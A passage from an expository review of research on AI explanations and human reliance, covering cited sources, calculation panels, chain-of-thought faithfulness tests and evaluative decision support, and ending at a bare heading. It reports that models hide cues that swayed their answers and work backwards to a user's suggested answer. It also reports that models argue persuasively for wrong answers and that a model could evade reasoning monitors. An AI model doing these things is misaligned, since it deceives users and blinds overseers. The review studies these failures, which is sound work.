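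The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. With the AI in the experiment, links alone did best, at 52.6%, which is barely better than a coin toss. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, links and an explanation together would do best, because agreeing with such a system is usually right. This assumes that people would follow right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas a hospital might reasonably accept a few more rejections of good advice to avoid one dangerous prescription.

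When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links to sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though 68% of those people had followed the wrong answer. Several participants wrote that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the links closed. As in the earlier experiments, those who opened links may have been more careful. But the 24% is slightly higher than the 19.5% who answered correctly when Theta's wrong answers had no links. If links helped only when opened, and more careful people opened them, those who left them closed should have scored below 19.5%. Either unopened links made some people reconsider, or the difference is due to chance.

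An explanation could expose a mistake if it contained something readers could check without leaving the page. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million in South America, which is about half, not two-thirds. People followed 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent.

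The experiment probably overstates how much links help in everyday use, because its links were all real and relevant and the pages tended to be accurate. If the cited page often fails to support the claim, as Onweller and colleagues found, opening it will sometimes waste the reader's time. But a page that contradicts the answer could still help a reader who has doubts.

### Documents on the same screen

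Warren and colleagues used claims from professional fact-checking sites, including one that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this claim false with a certainty of only 31%. One of the documents showed that the claim misrepresented a quotation. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

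In early trials, people were free to judge the claims true or false, and they focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI. The researchers therefore asked people instead whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The final results describe how people use evidence to check an AI. The early trials suggest that people with two short documents and enough time may not need the AI at all.

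In the main experiment, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where overreliance appeared much higher. People who were unsure could choose more research, which made wrong verdicts easier to avoid but also led people to pass up 27% of the right ones.

One group received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third received only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. In the third group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups that received explanations. People seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries that saved them some reading. This did not measurably harm their decisions, since the three groups followed wrong verdicts at similar rates, between 32%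 and 39%. Some participants said comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI well whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. Testing that would require a group with no documents.

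The researchers left source names out of the documents so that people's opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. The instructions said only that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many participants disliked this and tried to guess how trustworthy a document was from its style, and above all from whether it contained statistics, which is a poor sign of reliability. In ordinary use, readers can see the publisher's name, which is useful but also gives them a reason to trust a page they haven't read.

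### Citations that lead to a calculation

Law and colleagues built a chatbot that analyses what visitors do on a website, with citations that record how it produced a figure. In their example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases between cart and checkout, and a product manager wants to know which users the figure covers.

When she moves the cursor over the figure, a panel shows the steps. The program selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that visitors added something to the cart in 67.3% of them and reached the checkout in 36%, and subtracted the second percentage from the first. She learns that the figure is a share of all these visits, not just of those with something in the cart.

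The program stores each calculation in a table and labels every result, and the language model attaches the relevant label to each figure it writes. The label leads to a calculation that the program ran, whereas a citation to a web page shows at most that the page was available. The model could still attach the wrong label or misreport the result, but the manager could then see that the figure in the sentence did not match the one in the panel.

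The researchers tested the citations in two experiments, each with 90 people who did some data analysis at work. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the claims, a third also saw the code behind them, and the rest saw the panel. In the first experiment, all the claims were right, and people rated them higher with code or a panel than with neither. A persuasive but useless explanation could have had the same effect, so this result gives little evidence about appropriate reliance.

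In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

| Average rating | Claim alone | With code | With panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones, so they couldn't tell them apart. Those with the code could tell them apart to some extent, and those with the panel did so very well.

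However, the panel group had a large advantage because the interface marked only the wrong claims in red, caught all of them, and highlighted each discrepancy. The ratings therefore show mainly that people believe a warning that is never mistaken. A real checker would miss some errors and flag some correct figures, and people who had learned to look for red might stop reading the panels for unmarked claims.

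Two of the planted errors suggest how the panel could help readers without the red marking. In one, the chatbot stated that email brought in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the figure was for visitors of all ages. The steps in the panel did not include selecting that age group, and a careful reader could have noticed this without understanding code. The experiment did not test whether people would notice the missing step unaided. It also did not test whether they would open the panel, because it was already on the screen. Law and colleagues also point out that they measured how accurate the claims seemed to people, not whether people made better decisions.

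## Language models asked why: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Law and colleagues' chatbot could link a figure to a stored calculation, and MYCIN could print the rule it had run. A language model that recommends an antibiotic directly from a patient's details has no such record to show, so if the doctor types "why?", it generates more text.

### Reasoning text, summaries and later rationales

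A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each from the text before it. Text the model writes can therefore have influenced its recommendation only if that text came before the recommendation.

| What the user sees | Who writes it | When | Can it have influenced the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model | Before the recommendation | Yes |
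| Summary of the reasoning text | Usually a second model | Once there is reasoning text to summarise | No |
| Rationale in reply to "why?" | The model | After the recommendation | No |

Many current models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that the patient's kidneys are too weak for nitrofurantoin, those words become part of the input from which it computes the recommendation. They can influence the choice, but the model might have recommended the same drug whatever reasoning it wrote.

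Developers often show users a summary instead of the full reasoning text. Even if the reasoning text is faithful, the summary can leave out the sentence that mattered most, and the user won't notice.

When the doctor asks "why?", the model has already recommended nitrofurantoin, and its reply has to continue that conversation. Some systems also delete the earlier reasoning text before the model replies. The stated rationale is therefore a reconstruction, though it may still be right, because the same model is processing the same patient details and may respond to them as it did before.

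The order of sentences within a single reply matters too. An answer that begins "Nitrofurantoin, because" gives its reasons after the choice. If the answer instead compares several drugs before naming one, the comparison could have shaped the choice, unless the model had already chosen in reasoning text that the doctor can't see.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons off its output, but they can supply a reason themselves and see whether the model mentions it. The test has four steps:

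1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue favours.
4. Check whether the text that accompanies the new answer mentions the cue.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the count of switches needs a correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions with four options each. After the cue, it switches to the answer the cue favours 60 times and to one of the two remaining answers 8 times, or about 4 times each. Random switching therefore explains about 4 of the 60 switches, and the cue probably caused the other 56 or so. If the model mentions the cue in 14 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 14/56, or 25%. In the other 42, the cue changed the answer and the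 model gave other reasons.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete, with cues such as a user's suggestion or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote their explanations before answering, so the explanations could have influenced the answers. Even so, when Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, they found only one that mentioned it.

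Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the exercise on models trained to write out long reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the cue was also longer on average, at about 2,100 tokens for Claude compared with 1,400 when it mentioned the cue. Users therefore can't rely on long, thorough reasoning as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

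The test covers only the one cause the researchers planted, so a low disclosure rate doesn't mean that the stated reasons had no effect. The planted cues are also so easy to use that a model can follow one, such as "the user thinks it is C", without writing about it. If a cue takes several steps of calculation, the model has to work through them in its written reasoning. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models nearly always wrote down how they used these harder cues.

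Unfortunately, the easy cues are the ones that occur in a clinic. A doctor might write, "I was thinking of nitrofurantoin, what do you suggest?" If this remark sways the recommendation but the rationale mentions only the patient's kidney function, the doctor will take the answer as independent support for his own idea. MYCIN, by contrast, listed a doctor's own suggestion among its reasons if he asked for them.

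### Results from 2026

It is hard to say whether the 25% has improved. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically cover it in its safety reports, so a hospital choosing between two models can't directly compare their scores.

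*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 recent models by deleting one sentence of their reasoning text at a time and checking whether the answer changed. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and solving school maths problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, depended more on their written steps.

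"Decorative" may be too harsh, because a sentence can also be unnecessary when another one repeats it, and recognizing that a glowing film review is positive doesn't require written steps. The test does show that a visible chain of reasoning is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. Calling a mode "reasoning" doesn't establish that dependence either, since Grok-4 scored lower on the sentiment task in its "reasoning" mode than without it.

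Explanations that models give after answering have done poorly in a task closer to office work. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two records describe the same thing, as a hospital must when it matches a blood test to a patient. The models also generated explanations of which details had mattered and which changes would reverse the answer. Such explanations are easy to check by making the change and running the model again. Across ten datasets, they were often unstable and only weakly faithful.

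Established methods, which run the model on many altered records, were much more trustworthy but cost too much to use routinely with language models. Teofili and colleagues therefore used the model's own explanation as a first guess about which details to alter. The resulting explanations were similar in quality to those from the established methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

A doctor could do something similar by hand. If the model's stated reason for recommending nitrofurantoin is that the patient's kidneys are healthy, he can open a new conversation, enter the same case with a much lower kidney function reading, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the one that mattered. He should repeat the question once or twice because answers vary, and each conversation must be new so that the model's input doesn't include its earlier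 recommendation.

Developers also use reasoning text to watch for misbehaviour. They call it "monitorable" if someone reading it can detect what they are looking for, even if it is not a complete account. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

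A doctor asking about antibiotics gives no such instruction, so these results are only weak evidence about the answers he gets. They matter to him indirectly, because he usually sees only a summary of the text and relies on the developer to examine the full version.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The tests so far compare inputs with outputs. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) instead traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

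When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned its own way of adding, but its description presumably came from people's written explanations.

In a second example, the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which the model could not work out, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering 4, so it looked like an independent check. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing a value for the cosine that would produce the user's answer.

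A hospital could not yet use tracing to audit recommendations. The researchers traced a simplified stand-in for the model and got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried.

### Judging the argument instead of its origin

The school method is a good way to check that 36 + 59 = 95, although the model did not use it. The invented cosine is equally unfaithful to the model's actual computation, but anyone with a calculator can detect the invention. In both cases the user can judge the answer without knowing how the model reached it.

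The best reason not to dismiss unfaithful rationales is that people can judge an argument without knowing whether it reports the model's actual reasoning. Fok and Weld make a similar point about single decisions, and the analyst who objected to FINALYZER's reasoning about asset turnover found the flaw without asking whether the program had really reasoned that way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests treating language models as advocates, who supply arguments while people decide. A court likewise judges a barrister's arguments whether or not they are what convinced the barrister. But a court hears barristers from both sides, and the proposal similarly depends on several models supplying different arguments, which a user who asks only one model "why?" does not get.

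People's ability to judge the arguments also matters, and language models are skilled at defending bad answers. In experiments reported in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain wrong answers. The explanations made those answers look right to both people and other models. Common tactics were to reframe the question and to mention only the details that favoured the wrong answer. A doctor who asks "why nitrofurantoin?" after a system wrongly recommends it is unknowingly making much the same request.

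*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a language model's help. Such questions should suit people who judge arguments on their merits, because everything needed to answer them is on the page. Participants did 10% better with the model than without it. But when the researchers arranged for the model to be right half the time, people using it were 4% less accurate than the model alone, so they evidently had trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones.

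One reason may be the effort of checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* mentions a reading exercise in which examining the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the exercise oneself, and people tended to accept the AI's answer.

### Predicting the next answer

A rationale can also be useful if it helps the user predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose the model's stated reason for choosing nitrofurantoin is that the patient's kidney function is above a certain level. The doctor can then expect a different recommendation for a patient below that level. If he is right, he has learned something true about the model from the rationale, even if it left out that his own remark also helped decide the recommendation.

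*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests of this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for a changed input. The second test is more demanding, because an explanation that only repeats the answer would pass the first.

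The explanation's contribution is the difference it makes to the accuracy of the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, people and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions first without its explanation and then with it. Raw differences can mislead, because a good predictor has less room to improve. One solution is to divide by the room that was left:

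*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)*

If a predictor gets 70% right without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. A stronger predictor that goes from 90% to 93% also gains 30%, although its raw improvement is a third as large.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) uses a normalised measure to evaluate explanations from 18 leading models. In one dataset, on heart disease, the model under test makes a prediction about a patient and explains it, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer about a related patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested. Mayne and colleagues also conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. If so, the reasons a model gives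 after its answer are sometimes more than a plausible guess.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from the same kind of test, using two Qwen models and five predictors of very different ability. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong. The paper suggests that the conflict with Mayne and colleagues may come from the choice of tasks. This seems reasonable, because when a case is a short table of facts about a patient, naming two or three of them narrows down the model's behaviour a good deal, while behaviour in open-ended conversations is much harder to summarise.

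*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models used to predict a model's answers tend to solve the task themselves. For example, a predictor asked whether a model will recommend nitrofurantoin for a patient with failing kidneys can answer "no" from medical knowledge and ignore the explanation. In these tests, explanations improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount.

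Hiding the names of the possible answers stops the predictor from using its own knowledge, but it also lets an explanation raise the score just by revealing what the hidden names are. If the options are "class A" and "class B", for example, the explanation can reveal which one means nitrofurantoin. In one comparison, explanations that only revealed what the classes meant scored higher than methods that described the model.

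A predictor that can solve the task itself doesn't need the explanation to predict the model's answer when the model is right. The explanation can therefore help most when the model is about to make a mistake, which is also when a user most needs to predict its answer. An average over all cases can hide how much the explanation helps when the model is wrong. Many of these predictors are also language models, which may not react to explanations as people do. In the 2024 study of explanations for wrong answers, people's ratings of individual explanations were almost uncorrelated with the models' ratings.

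Even with a perfect prediction, the doctor would know only what the model will recommend. The prediction helps him catch errors if he learns something general from it, such as that the model ignores the age of a blood test. He would then know to check the date himself.

### Pass or reject, with and without reasons

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how written rationales affect real decisions. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to review 48 submissions to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve for projects with a social purpose. The screeners decided which submissions should go on to the next round, and GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each one.

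There were three conditions, and each screener worked under two of them:

- No AI: screeners saw only the submission.
- Bare recommendation: they also saw GPT-4's verdict.
- Recommendation with rationale: they saw the verdict and GPT-4's written reasons.

Lane and colleagues are explicit that the rationales were plausible narratives and not a view into how GPT-4 had reached its verdicts.

With either form of AI advice, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission. The effect of the rationale depended on the criterion. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, which a screener can check against the facts in the submission, the rationale made no significant difference. On subjective grounds, which depend on personal judgement and are harder to check, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and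 non-experts reacted alike.

Records of mouse activity show that screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it had a rationale. They may have found mistakes by looking closely, or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

According to the consultancy Okoone's account of the paper, screeners without AI matched GPT-4's verdicts 54% of the time, compared with about 75% for screeners who saw those verdicts. The researchers judged the quality of the decisions against the verdicts of four experts. Recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts' verdicts, but recommendations with rationales did not. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the paper's explanation that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a screener rightly overrules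 the AI. The rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that the experts wanted to advance.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI advice improved screening when it came with rationales. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version based on 3,002 decisions, reports that both kinds of AI advice beat screening without AI and that rationales added nothing to bare recommendations. The Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an account by one of the researchers, also reports that AI advice improved screening with or without explanations. The version reported in 2026 found an improvement only for bare recommendations. The claim that rationales cancel the benefit of AI advice is therefore less certain than the claim that they made people more compliant without improving their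 decisions, which appears in both versions of the paper.

People can follow useful advice more often without making more accurate decisions, as an invented example shows. GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 submissions, and 75 of those recommendations are right. Screeners who see only the verdicts overrule 30 of them, 15 correctly. If reading the rationales then leads them to drop 10 of their 30 objections, 5 of which were correct, agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 80%. Accuracy stays at 75%, because the screeners now correctly reject five more weak submissions but wrongly reject five more good ones. The AI is right three-quarters of the time overall but only half the time in the cases screeners doubt, and a rationale can change the outcome only in those cases.

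Rejecting a good submission may do more harm than passing a weak one, because the weak one gets another look in the next round while the good one is out of the competition. MIT Solve warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. It says its AI tool halved screening time, but with more than 2,900 applications in 2025, even a small rise in wrongful rejections could affect many projects. In fraud detection, by contrast, an organisation might welcome a rationale that makes staff more willing to stop a suspicious payment.

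Like the benchmark in the FINALYZER study, this one measures agreement with experts rather than later success, and four experts could be wrong about an unconventional idea.

The screeners saw the rationales without asking for them. Since people tend to ask when they have doubts, a "why?" button could show the persuasive text to the people whose objections are most worth keeping, but it could also spare everyone else from reading it. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger because it didn't include such a button.

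## Evaluative AI: asking for alternatives and the evidence for each

GPT-4's rationales gave the MIT Solve screeners reasons for one verdict and none for the other. Most decision-support systems work this way, so a user who asks "why?" gets only the case for the answer the system has already chosen. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that these systems instead present the evidence for and against each option.

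Miller imagines two friends. Bluster always offers an opinion, however unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise, but rarely offers an opinion. When an audience of more than 100 people had to choose between the two friends, three preferred Bluster. Miller wants software to behave like Prudence and calls this "evaluative AI". It is also known as hypothesis-driven support, where a hypothesis is any option the user is considering.

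The system can still narrow the options. Miller's prototype for skin lesions covers seven diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, and the doctor decides which to examine. Miller considers it insufficient to hide a recommendation until the user asks for it, as in the meal-planning experiment, because the system still recommends an option, only later.

Miller argues that experts already work like this, using intuition to find a few candidates and then testing them. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

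### One lesion in two formats

In Miller's example, a doctor is examining a lesion on a patient's back. Scarring and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that rarely spreads, while an asymmetric shape and a recent change of colour count against it. The other possible diagnoses are melanoma, which is much more dangerous, and actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer.

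Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, score each finding by its "weight of evidence":

*weight of evidence = log (how often the finding occurs with this diagnosis ÷ how often it occurs with the others)*

With base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 means the finding is twice as common with this diagnosis as with the others, and −1 means half as common. The table gives invented frequencies, with weights in brackets. It assumes that the three diagnoses are equally common and that the findings occur independently.

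| Finding | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Actinic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 40% (+2.0) | 5% (−2.5) | 15% (−0.6) |
| Bleeding | 60% (+1.0) | 40% (0.0) | 20% (−1.3) |
| Asymmetric shape | 20% (−1.0) | 60% (+1.6) | 20% (−1.0) |
| Recent colour change | 20% (−1.0) | 60% (+1.6) | 20% (−1.0) |
| Total weight | +1.0 | +0.7 | −3.9 |
| Resulting probability | 53% | 40% | 7% |

A system like Bluster would recommend a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma because of the scarring and bleeding. Both reasons are faithful to the model, but the doctor would not learn that melanoma was a close second. In the evaluative format, she selects basal cell carcinoma and sees two findings for it and two against. She then selects melanoma and sees that the two findings against basal cell carcinoma support melanoma.

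She may also have information the model lacks, such as that the scar comes from an old biopsy. If she disregards the scarring, the total falls to −1.0 for basal cell carcinoma and rises to +3.2 for melanoma, whose probability goes from 40% to 82%. With only the recommendation, she could have dismissed the scarring as a reason but would not have known which diagnosis the remaining findings supported. Le and colleagues allow for disregarding a finding with an importance score, which a clinician could set to zero for something irrelevant, such as dense hair in the image.

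### What the list leaves out

A list of alternatives can remind a doctor of a diagnosis she had not considered, but only if the model includes that disease. Even then, she may never look at the four diagnoses that the prototype does not highlight.

The weights also don't include how common each disease is. If the clinic sees eight basal cell carcinomas for every melanoma, the odds favor basal cell carcinoma by 32 to 3, not 4 to 3. A doctor who compared only the totals would think the two diagnoses were much closer in probability than they are.

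When there are only two options, evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other. A loan officer who has seen all the evidence for and against approving a loan would learn nothing from a second list about refusing it.

The alternatives in the table existed before the doctor asked about them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind that generates evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses from an image. A language model, by contrast, may recommend nitrofurantoin without having compared it with anything. If the doctor then asks for alternatives, the model generates them in response, and may include fosfomycin without having considered it for the first answer. The doctor can still check whether fosfomycin suits the patient, but its presence on the list doesn't show that it was the model's second choice.

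### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues tested the format with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights for and against it. A second group saw those weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices, again without a prediction.

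| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's price when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Chose the AI's price when it was wrong (overreliance) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes spent | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalises confident mistakes. Someone who is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.81 on that question, and someone who is 40% sure scores 0.16. The third group did significantly better on this measure than the other two. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

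People who saw the evidence for every price were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They chose the AI's price about 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 8 points for people who saw the prediction.

However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Compared with the usual format, showing all three prices prevented about 21 cases of overreliance per 100 wrong predictions and added about 7 cases of underreliance per 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the two effects would cancel out at about 76% accuracy. Above that, the usual format would lead to appropriate reliance more often.

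In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw all the evidence used it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices were almost tied. But seeing all the evidence did little to protect them when it was misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct price was high.

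### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4 generated the AI's output in advance, and the researchers set it to be right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the AI designs, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

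The designs did affect how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as

*c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]*

where Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. As an invented example, two analysts each search 100 files, of which 50 match a suspect. The first finds 45 of the matches and wrongly flags 15 other files. The second finds 35 and wrongly flags 5. Both are right 80 times, but the first has a threshold of −0.38 and the second +0.38. An innocent person would much rather be in the second analyst's files.

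Compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation. Exploring evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. When people could explore alternatives and also saw a recommendation, their thresholds fell by 0.21, so adding a list of alternatives beneath the recommendation may not be enough to prevent this.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", which seems too strong. The baseline threshold in their analysis was 1.16, where zero means leaning neither way, so people seem to have been very reluctant to accept a theme initially. Recommendations moved them towards the middle. That would be bad for a forensic analyst who must avoid false accusations, but possibly good for a doctor screening for melanoma. Their claim that experts are just as susceptible is also weak, because it relies on differences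 in task knowledge among lay participants.

### Requesting a second opinion

A user who wants an alternative can also ask another person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In their first experiment, some participants also always saw another person's verdict. When that person usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. Because most of the AI's advice was right, that amounts to about three mistakes avoided and between four and five new ones per 100 reviews.

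Their third experiment, with 336 people, showed the second opinion only when participants pressed a button. Only 34% of participants whose peers usually agreed and 39% of those whose peers usually disagreed ever pressed it. Those who pressed it asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% compared with 47% in the first group, and 43% compared with 37% in the second), but the difference was not quite significant. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose significantly, while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly.

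The more favourable result in the abstract comes from an exploratory analysis of the 31 people who had asked an agreeing peer at least once. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no button. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in underreliance. But the matching used characteristics such as age, education and scores on a short reasoning test. As in the face-matching experiments, those who asked may therefore already have been more sceptical of the AI.

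### "Why not the one I would have chosen?"

The second opinions came without reasons, so a user who saw a disagreement had to work out the reason for it. A contrastive explanation gives the reason by comparing the system's choice with the one the user had in mind. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it keeps the facts of the case the same.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that she can do it indoors. The contrastive explanation states that many people would choose resistance training, which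 may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

A model trained on earlier participants' decisions predicted what most people would choose, so users did not have to name their alternative. The resulting explanations improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing decision accuracy. Having people enter their own choice first made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but it left them feeling less competent and less in control.

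Miller counts contrastive explanation as Bluster's method because it gives reasons for the system's choice. If pilates were the wrong answer, the explanation would give a user who had the right answer reasons to abandon it. The extra skill might help people notice such errors later, but the experiment covered only short-term learning. Buçinca and colleagues also mention a fact-checking study that comes closer to Prudence's method. A language model gave reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false, which reduced overreliance on its wrong predictions.

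### Splitting one piece of advice

Conflicting evidence can help only if people respond to it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from the photographs alone, the specifications alone, and both together. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two verdicts. Half of each group received written explanations.

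| Appropriate reliance | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall and partial verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the overall verdict alone and by 3.8 points with the partial verdicts. The combined effect was statistically significant. But explanations did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Participants with explanations scored higher because they followed correct advice more often. The AI was correct on 75% of the cars, so a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored higher than all four groups.

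Splitting the advice raised appropriate reliance by about 2 points on average, which was not significant. People followed right advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%), and both differences were significant.

The effect came entirely from cars on which the partial verdicts agreed. When people saw that agreement, the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict barely changed that share (46.2% without it and 46.7% with it). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust its advice more. In ordinary use, agreement might be a reason, but a weaker one than it appears when both verdicts come from the same model, because they may share its mistakes.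 The same caution applies to a doctor who asks one language model for the case for nitrofurantoin and then for the case against fosfomycin.

### Too little time and too few options

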